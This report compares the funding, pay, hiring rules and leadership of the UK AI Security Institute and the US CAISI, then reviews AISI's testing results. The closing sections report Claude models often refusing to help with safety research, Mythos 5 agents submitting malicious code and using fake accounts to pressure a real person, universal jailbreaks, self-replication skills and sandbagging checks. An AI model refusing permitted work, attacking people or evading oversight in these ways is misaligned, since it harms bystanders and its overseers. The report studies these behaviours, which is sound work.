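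NIST's other AI money pays for work such as technical standards and its guide to managing AI risks. Some of this work helps CAISI, since anyone who tests models can use better ways to measure their reliability. But counting the whole $55 million as CAISI's budget would be misleading.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's base at $11 million but doesn't explain the extra million. It also shows how far spending can differ from appropriations. For fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026, it planned to commit $70 million against a new appropriation of $56 million, and most of the difference appears to be money left over from the year before. NIST doesn't break these amounts down for CAISI, so the centre may have spent noticeably more or less than $10 million in either year.

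Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has a two-year, $10 million loan on top of its $10 million appropriation. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their computer systems. In summer 2026, Transformer put CAISI's budget for that year at $15 million, counting the appropriation and half the loan. NIST's 2025 accounts include a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernisation from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. This may be part of the loan, but NIST doesn't connect it with CAISI.

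The loan is less useful than an appropriation of the same size because agencies normally repay the fund out of later budgets. The fund's purpose also suggests that the money is for computing systems, which would help CAISI run more tests but wouldn't pay the specialists who design them. When the two years end, CAISI will be back to its appropriation unless Congress has raised it.

### The administration's request for fiscal 2027

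The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million or $28 million, depending on the source. NIST's submission gives an increase of $16 million, to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. The presentation's figures apparently include an inflation adjustment that the submission lists separately. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million in 2026 to $73 million in 2027, and the submission lists $0.9 million of that as inflation and $16.1 million as the increase. Since the inflation money is for all of NIST's AI work, $27 million is probably the more accurate figure for CAISI.

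The administration wanted to cut nearly everything else at NIST. CAISI's increase is the only one in the agency's list of programme changes, while quantum science would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. This does not look like a plan to let CAISI decline, although the White House has interfered with the centre in other ways.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values". NIST also breaks down the increase by type of cost:

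| What the increase would buy in fiscal 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 34 new posts, many of them vacant for part of the year | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services from outside government | $2.1 million |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Grants and everything else | $2.1 million |

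So less than a third would go to CAISI's own employees in the first year. About as much would go to contracts and outside services, which makes sense because CAISI needs specialists in several fields but may not need each of them all year.

NIST said it would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, and four with the existing budget. From 2029 the numbers would be twelve and five. CAISI would also use the extra $16 million for unpublished tests and research, so dividing it by the four extra reports in 2027 doesn't give the cost of a report. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. As long as that continues, CAISI could receive the full increase and still miss the target that NIST used to justify it.

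### What Congress has enacted

Congress has not yet enacted an increase. On 13 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee voted along party lines to approve its version of the bill that funds NIST, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). Gates and Szakal put NIST's laboratory programmes, which include the AI work, at $725.4 million in that version, down from $843.9 million in 2026. Their summary doesn't break this sum down by programme.

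The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its drafts in November. Its summary of the relevant bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the $854 million the administration requested, and mentions AI as one of the fields the money should support. The summary has no separate figure for CAISI. A larger total for NIST makes it easier to find $16 million for the centre, but the Senate could also use the money to reverse the cuts to other programmes.

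Until the two chambers agree, a stopgap law keeps the government open. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. The stopgap funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. At a rate of $10 million a year, CAISI gets about $2 million for those 72 days.

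Another stopgap may follow. In late November the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in the next one. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* names only military ones: munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence project. Without an exception, CAISI would probably stay near its old budget even though the administration has asked for more. Such delays make long projects hard to plan. In November CAISI could count on only a few more weeks of money, while AISI knows most of its funding until 2030 and can start a cyber range that will take a year to build.

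### Bills that would authorise more

Members of Congress have also tried to set CAISI's funding through separate legislation. These bills would authorize spending up to a given amount, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The bill that has gone furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's present appropriation but less than the administration's request. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill on 25 June, and according to FedScoop the vote was unanimous.

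Obernolte thinks CAISI needs much more money. At a hearing in July, he told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources, partly because it has to compete with private companies for staff, but he didn't endorse a figure in FedScoop's account of the hearing.

FedScoop and Transformer give different accounts of why the $100 million isn't in the bill. According to FedScoop, Obernolte offered an amendment in committee, said that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, and withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources said that a House rule had stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the appropriations committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. Both accounts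 may describe the same event, since members sometimes present an amendment that the rules don't allow so that the committee can discuss it, then withdraw it. If Transformer's sources are right, the $20 million reflects a procedural limit and is weak evidence of what the committee thought CAISI needed.

Obernolte's wider AI bill, drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, also contains the $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of 24 November, gives the amount as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The bill's Republican backers hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Transformer reported in the summer that most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, and that this had "all but killed" its chances. Even if the bill passes, CAISI won't receive $100 million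 unless the appropriators agree.

| Proposal | Amount for CAISI | Would it provide money by itself? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27–28 million | Yes, if Congress appropriated it | Congress had not finished the spending bill |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | No | The House science committee had approved it |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | No | Obernolte had withdrawn it |
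| Obernolte and Trahan's wider bill | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | No | Backers hoped to pass it by 3 January |

OpenAI is among those urging policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Developers have some reason to want a well-funded federal tester, since it could spare them from dealing with many state regulators, but OpenAI's support is also consistent with a real concern about safety.

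### Six, eight or nine times as much

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ by a third or more. Transformer reports that AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and dividing the most commonly cited figures gives nearly nine. All three ratios are correct for the amounts they compare.

The calculation is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{AISI's budget in pounds} \times 1.34}{\text{CAISI's budget in dollars}}$$

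and the results depend mostly on the denominator:

| AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, the appropriation | 8.8 |
| £66 million ($88 million) | $11 million, NIST's base | 8.0 |
| £60 million ($80 million), the settlement's average | $10 million, the appropriation | 8.0 |
| £66 million ($88 million) | $15 million, with half of the loan | 5.9 |
| £66 million ($88 million) | $56 million, all of NIST's AI work | 1.6 |

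Transformer's ratio includes the loan, because the article itself gives the $15 million figure. The Associated Press gives $10 million for CAISI, so it probably used a figure near £60 million for AISI. The exchange rate matters less. The first ratio would be 8.3 at $1.25 to the pound and 9.2 at $1.40.

A ratio of about six is right for comparing how many tests each institute could pay for in 2026, since CAISI could spend the loan. Eight or nine is better for comparing what each government has committed to in the longer run. The ratio of 1.6 compares a testing institute with a much broader standards programme, and is useful mainly as a warning against citing NIST's $55 million or $56 million as if CAISI controlled it.

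None of these ratios accounts for the institutes' duties other than testing, or for differences in prices. A pound of salary doesn't buy the same amount of a specialist's time in London as $1.34 does in Washington or San Francisco. But these adjustments would have to be enormous to make the two budgets equal.

The gap between the two budgets could change quickly. If Congress grants the request in full and AISI's extra £120 million covers four years, AISI will have about $121 million a year, 4.3 times CAISI's $28 million. If Congress appropriates $100 million instead, CAISI will have nearly as much as AISI. If the stopgaps continue and the loan runs out, AISI's budget could be twelve times CAISI's.

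### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The October package also included a new organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which readers could easily confuse with AISI. The British government is giving the lab £100 million as part of a £165 million programme. The remaining £65 million is for tracking diseases and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the most important pathogens. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's total funding at up to £300 million, which includes up to £200 million in commitments from two companies.

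The announcement, as reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists those commitments by company. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through a biodefence programme called Rosalind. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, are to collaborate on research.

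The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks sooner and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Testing whether a new model could help someone make a weapon remains AISI's job, so the £100 million shouldn't count towards AISI's budget or as spending on tests. The lab might still help indirectly. Its biologists could advise AISI on how dangerous a model's answer is, and its work with frontier models would show where they succeed and fail in real laboratory research.

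Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are giving credits and model access but no cash. A credit is a prepaid right to use a company's models. If the companies value the credits at their usual selling prices, the contribution costs them less than its face value, and any credits the lab doesn't use cost them almost nothing. At $25 per million tokens, £100 million buys about 5.4 trillion tokens. A new laboratory may struggle to use that many, and it can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a freezer.

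The credits also raise a concern about independence. AISI tests the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same government would now rely on these companies for up to two-thirds of the lab's resources. AISI doesn't receive the credits, so the danger is indirect. If AISI were about to publish a finding that embarrassed one of the companies, that company could hint that its support for the lab was in doubt. Ministers who had just presented the lab as a major achievement might then ask AISI to soften or delay the finding. The Associated Press describes a similar weakness in private evaluation firms, since the big developers can limit their access or stop using their services.

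There are also personal links. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Connections like this make formal safeguards more important, though this one doesn't show that anything improper happened.

The lab's credits probably add only a little to the pressure these companies can put on AISI. AISI already depends on the companies for early access to their models, and a company that wanted to punish it could withdraw that access. The lab also has no role in judging whether a model is safe to release, and if one company left, the lab could use another's models.

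The Treasury calls the credits "a vote of confidence" in British leadership. The government comes closest to addressing the concern with its plan to make the lab an independent non-profit organisation. Ministers also want philanthropic donors to contribute, which would reduce the companies' share. But legal independence protects the lab mainly from ministers, and the lab will need the companies' models whatever its legal form. A contract that guaranteed the credits for several years, regardless of what AISI published, would address the problem more directly.

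## Whom can the two institutes hire and keep?

AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, while CAISI's appropriation could pay for fewer than 50 people in total. But the two institutes offer technical staff almost the same maximum salary, about $195,000 a year, so the gap in headcount must have other causes. The most likely are the number of posts each budget can support, the rules on nationality and security clearance, and, at CAISI, repeated changes of leadership.

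### How many people work there

The published figures for AISI conflict. AISI claims over 100 technical staff on its website. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, gives the same figure and puts the whole organisation at approximately 200, including people in policy, operations and national security. But a New York Times article from May, republished by The Indian Express, gives the total as "roughly 100 employees", probably because the newspaper mistook the technical staff for the whole institute. Another page on AISI's site still lists "over 30 technical staff", evidently an older figure.

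CAISI's size is harder to establish. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes the centre as a startup within government but gives no headcount, and ABC News calls it "tiny". We can estimate an upper limit from its budget. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* advertised a technical post in early 2026 at a salary between $121,785 and $197,200. If we take the midpoint and assume that benefits add 35%, an employee costs about $215,000 a year. The $10 million appropriation could pay for 46 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts. If a quarter of the money went on computing and contracts, CAISI could employ about 35.

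| Assumption about CAISI | CAISI's staff | AISI's 200 staff as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The whole appropriation pays for staff | 46 | 4.3 |
| Three quarters of it pays for staff | 35 | 5.7 |
| The ratio is exactly three | 67 | 3.0 |

The claim that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI is therefore plausible. It would be false only if CAISI had at least 67 people, about 20 more than its appropriation could support. CAISI could have that many, because other organizations may pay its guest researchers and officials on loan, and NIST could use some of its other AI money. The 34 new posts in the administration's budget request would almost double a staff of 35.

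### What AISI pays

Ordinary British civil service salaries are too low to attract many AI researchers. AISI therefore adds a technical allowance to the base salary for the grade. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement with a deadline of 30 September 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 and gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | In dollars, at $1.34 |
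|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$127,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | $168,000–$181,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $194,000 |

An employee at the bottom of Level 5 receives a base salary of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380, a total of £105,000 that they can spend freely. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, or £17,851, to a pension. If the allowance counted towards the pension, the contribution would be £30,419, so paying part of the total as an allowance saves the government about £12,600 a year for each person at this level.

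Applicants could easily overestimate the pension. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advertisement, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, lists a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, or 28.97%. The same percentage of the base salary alone, which was then £42,495, would be £12,311. AISI's later advertisements specify that the percentage applies to base salary, so the smaller amount is probably right and the larger one appears to come from a standard template.

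AISI did not raise total pay between April and the summer. It increased the Level 5 base salary by £5,815 but cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff gained only about £1,685 a year in pension contributions.

Senior managers are paid on a separate scale. The June advertisement offered the director between £100,000 and £162,500, so a new director could earn less than a Level 5 researcher.

### How this compares with American pay

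CAISI's maximum salary of $197,200 is only 1.5% above AISI's. It matches the legal cap on most federal salaries, which is tied to the pay of a tier of senior officials, so CAISI can't simply offer more to an outstanding candidate. Its minimum salary of $121,785 is about £91,000, in the middle of AISI's Level 4. The CAISI notices require specialised experience and include no equivalent of AISI's lower grades.

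But equal salaries don't make the two institutes equally competitive. CAISI has offices in Washington and in San Francisco, where many of the leading AI companies are based, and it pays the same salaries in both cities. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice, gives a single range of $120,579 to $195,200 for one research post in either location. AISI is in London, which is cheaper to live in than San Francisco, although several of the same companies recruit there.

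AI companies pay far more than either government. According to The Indian Express, many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. A $2 million package, for example, would be about ten times AISI's maximum if it were annual pay, or about 2.6 times ($500,000 a year) if it were spread over four years, as company shares often are. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged at the July hearing that FedScoop covered that CAISI faces the same competition.

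Conflict-of-interest precautions can add to the financial cost of public service. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Indian Express reports that it could soon reach $900 billion. Shares worth $10,000 at the lower valuation would be worth about $2.25 million at the higher one, ignoring dilution. At CAISI, new staff must file a confidential financial disclosure and update it every year, according to a NIST notice for cyber specialists.

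AISI has still recruited well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than private companies offer. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its job advertisements emphasise benefits other than pay, such as access to unreleased models, direct influence on government, and freedom to publish. CAISI can offer the first two, but the halt to its publications makes it less attractive to researchers who want a public record of their work.

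Technical salaries are a modest share of AISI's budget. A hundred people at the midpoint of Level 5 cost about £12.8 million a year, including pension contributions but not payroll taxes, or 19% of the £66 million budget. AISI could afford to double its technical staff if it found enough good people willing to accept its salaries. CAISI's payroll probably takes most of its appropriation, so it would run out of money for new posts sooner.

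### Tours of duty

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The competition takes time, and the people AISI wants have other offers. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, reports in its article *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that AISI came to it with this problem in 2024. The candidates were among the most sought-after in their fields and had firm expectations about how employers recruit.

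One solution is to use exceptions to the rule. Departments may approve these themselves for up to two years, outside the most senior grades (Civil Service Commission, 2024). AISI has often used this option. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments since July 2024, written when it was AISI's parent department, describes many of its recent exceptions as appointments of technical staff to the institute. Some of these were short-term appointments of people whose skills the civil service lacked. Even AISI's head of testing had a temporary appointment, approved for 24 months in April 2025 (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

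Other people come on loan from government departments or secondment from public bodies. Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase to describe what he wanted at CAISI. A researcher who wouldn't leave a lucrative career permanently may be willing to interrupt it for two years.

CAISI can also skip part of the usual hiring process, because NIST may hire directly in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, without ranking the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. Under NIST's job notices for cyber specialists and evaluators of biological AI models, the centre can extend an appointment to as long as four years without another competition. Under both notices, new employees may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they must leave unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. Someone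 with a secure job elsewhere might hesitate over that condition. CAISI also gets access to people it doesn't employ by working with guest researchers and non-profit organisations.

The disadvantage of short appointments is constant recruitment. If an institute has $N$ posts and people stay for an average of $T$ years, it must fill $N/T$ posts a year to maintain its size:

| | Posts | Average stay | Replacements needed each year |
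|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's technical staff | 100 | 2 years | 50 |
| AISI's technical staff | 100 | 4 years | 25 |
| CAISI's whole staff, as estimated above | 35 | 4 years | 9 |

Many AISI staff probably renew or move to longer contracts, so 50 departures a year is a worst case. But even lower turnover disrupts long projects. Someone on a two-year appointment who spends six months learning the job and six months building a cyber range has only a year left to use and improve it.

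### Nationality and clearance

According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a red team there, a group that simulates attacks on AI systems. An exception was the April campaign for cyber researchers, which offered no visa sponsorship and was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to Europeans with settled status.

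CAISI's research post required US citizenship, so the centre could not have hired a British equivalent of Davies for it. The requirement also excludes many foreign researchers who already live in America and work for AI companies there.

Clearance narrows the field again:

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for technical staff | A criminal record check and a basic identity and background check | Varies by post; the biological-model notice lists no clearance |
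| Roles with access to secrets | Higher clearance for some posts, which AISI sponsors after making an offer | Cyber specialists and the chemical-biological lead must already hold a top-secret clearance |
| Residence needed for vetting | Usually two years or more in Britain, or ten for the highest level | Not given in the notices |

In the US, the cyber notice and a separate one for CAISI's lead biologist require a current "TS/SCI" clearance, which covers top-secret material and especially sensitive intelligence. According to both notices, the work needs immediate access to classified intelligence. The requirement saves CAISI from waiting for vetting, but it rules out gifted security researchers who have always worked for private companies. Most people who qualify already work for the military, the intelligence agencies or their contractors.

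AISI takes the opposite approach, which makes the residence rule a problem. A researcher who moves from California on a 24-month appointment would usually become eligible for Security Check clearance, the middle level, just as the appointment ended. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 advertisement from the AI Security Institute, is stricter and gives five years of residence as the norm. The careers page probably gives the minimum that vetting officials accept.

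Vetting also takes time, commonly months for the higher levels. If it took six months, a person on a two-year appointment would spend a quarter of it without access to classified work. Most of AISI's testing, such as studying jailbreaks, doesn't need such access. The delay matters most for tests involving nuclear weapons and the most sensitive questions in biology and cyber. AISI's hiring rules therefore suit tests that depend on machine learning skills, while CAISI's rules for its specialists work well for tests that require classified information.

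### Changes at the top

CAISI's leadership has been unstable since the change of administration. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and NIST lost staff that year as the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce. ABC News also mentions departures from the centre itself but gives no numbers.

In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the director's job at CAISI within days of getting it. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says this was because the White House discovered he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If the administration treats other candidates the same way, CAISI will struggle to recruit, because most people with experience of frontier models got it at a handful of companies. AISI, by contrast, advertises its former Anthropic employees as a strength.

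Burns's successor, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary on CNA, they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Given the informal reporting arrangement with the White House, the administration may have carried out part of the plan without a formal transfer. The three officials would be nearly a tenth of a staff of 35. The move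 might give CAISI more influence, but anyone considering a job there would have good reason to ask who would be in charge in a year.

AISI has also lost senior people. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. In May 2026 the institute had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The following month it advertised both of its top jobs, the scientific one in a posting titled *Chief Research Officer*. The two leaders were to run the institute as equals. The advertisement for the director set a non-binding expectation of three years in the job.

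AISI had permanent leaders again within months. In September Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair. On 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. Having two directors doesn't quite match the arrangement in the advertisement, so AISI may have changed its plans. Losing its leading scientists could still hurt recruitment, since researchers often choose a job for the people they will work with. No published account suggests that ministers forced any of the departures.

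### From headcount to coverage

The number of technical staff limits how many of the six risk domains an institute can test thoroughly, and some of those staff do other work. AISI also researches alignment and maintains testing software that other organisations use. CAISI has one team that assesses the frontier and tracks foreign competition, another that works on the security of AI agents, and a third that studies AI in real-world settings.

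| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 (published minimum) | 25 (assumed, from a staff of 35) |
| Technical staff per domain | 17 | 4 |
| Share who mainly test for the six domains | 60% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Testers per domain | 10 | 2 |

AISI's advertisements show what one team needs. The cyber vacancy describes work in at least six specialisms:

- designing cyber ranges and hacking challenges;
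- using penetration testing and reverse engineering tools;
- running the virtual machines and networks;
- building the software that lets a model act in a test;
- machine learning research;
- designing metrics and automated scoring.

One person may cover two of these specialisms, but few people are expert in more. A team needs 12 people, plus a programme manager, to have two in each specialism, so that work continues when someone leaves and a colleague can check the results. AISI's cyber team also tests autonomy and the ability to do AI research, so it covers much of the loss-of-control domain. If testers were divided equally among the domains, these two would have 20 between them, which would staff the cyber work and leave eight people for the rest.

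The misuse team, which tests safeguards, has different needs. It has advertised for research scientists to design experiments and research engineers to build the systems that run them. Their subjects include automated jailbreaks, attacks through poisoned training data, weaknesses in the services that let customers retrain a model, and ways to spot misuse across many conversations. Two people on each of these four subjects, plus a chemist or biologist, makes nine, so ten testers are enough.

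If CAISI divided its testers equally, it would have about two per domain. They could put ready-made questions to a model in every domain, but they couldn't build a cyber range or run a laboratory trial without outside help. CAISI would do better to concentrate on fewer domains. If all 12 or so of its testers worked on two, each domain would have about six, which is one for each specialism in a cyber team and nobody in reserve. Specialists on loan from other agencies could fill some of the gaps.

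These figures are rough, but even if CAISI had 35 technical staff and all of them tested models, it would have about six per domain, well below AISI's ten. CAISI also needs the same people for other duties. According to its recruitment page, it has 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan, or about two people per task with a staff of 35.

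## Which risks has the British institute tested?

AISI has reached step 4 of the coverage scale in five of the six risk domains. It has published nothing on the sixth, nuclear and radiological weapons. Within domains, it has tested biology in more depth than chemistry, and political persuasion in much more depth than fraud.

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps cyber attackers who are not experts, which tests of a model working alone on a cyber range can't show. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted cyber security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

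For most other domains, the main source is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task. AISI doesn't name the models because it wanted to show trends rather than rank developers, so outsiders can't check a result against a particular product.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, and gave them to both AI models and people with doctorates or similar experience. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% on those questions.

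Questions about failed experiments test skills closer to those a weapon maker would need. On the biology questions of this kind, experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. AISI also gave models photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, with the kind of question a novice would ask. Models first beat the experts at this in mid-2025. They did worse at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often joined them in the wrong order.

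These tests belong at step 3. Biology reaches step 4 because AISI also ran trials with novices. In one trial, people without a scientific background wrote a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds are not probabilities. AISI doesn't give the two success rates, and the size of the benefit depends on them:

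| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate implied by 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The benefit is large in all three cases. But the participants only wrote protocols. AISI later had some of these carried out in a laboratory to check that its scoring was sound.

AISI has also studied novices doing lab work. It reports that they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence of uplift. AISI gives no success rate for a group without a model, and in Hong and colleagues' trial five people completed the core tasks using only the internet. The correlation could also arise because persistent people both consult the model more and succeed more often.

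Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit on their main measure. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can help a novice write a good plan that the novice lacks the manual skill to carry out. AISI said it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, which would be very useful here.

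The published results on general-purpose models are also getting old, because the report covers models released up to October 2025. AISI returned to biology in October 2026 with two studies of specialised tools. One found that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. The other tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information, which would make restricting access to the original less effective.

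### Safeguards

AISI tests safeguards by attacking the systems that companies sell or are about to release, which places this work at step 4. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Safeguards have become harder to break in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the second's. In its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government refers to "huge strides" in safeguards.

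One pair of systems is limited evidence for that comparison. The expert broke the first with a publicly known method and had to invent a new one for the second, so the ratio depends partly on which methods were public at the time. AISI reports that progress has been much slower for other kinds of harmful request, for some companies' systems, and for open-weight models, whose users can remove the protections. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

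More capable models are not reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concludes that the developer's effort matters most. AISI ran the competition with the security company Gray Swan, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that it exposed 62,000 vulnerabilities. AISI's own red team is too small to have produced that many attacks.

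### Loss of control

AISI measures what a model could do if it tried to escape control, and whether it would try. The evidence on ability is at about step 3, although AISI reports no human scores for its self-replication tests. The evidence on behaviour reaches step 4.

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI used 11 of the tests to track progress. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

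A model that scores 60% is still far from being able to replicate itself. The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and AISI runs them separately, whereas a model replicating outside the tests would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because models did worst at the late stages, installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI stresses that models made these gains in controlled, simplified environments.

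Models could also deliberately do badly on a test to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. To find out whether they do it unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning about underperforming, and found none. If the monitor catches every case, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 900 such runs involves sandbagging. But the monitor could only find intentions that a model had written down, and AISI accepts that the monitor may have missed some.

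Other tests use a model as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it has chances to sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models this way and found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models in April 2026, including Mythos Preview, and again found no unprompted sabotage. They added a second test that places the model partway through work where sabotage has already begun and measures whether the model continues it.

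AISI found much more worrying behaviour by accident during cyber testing in summer 2026, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. In AISI's follow-up investigation, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

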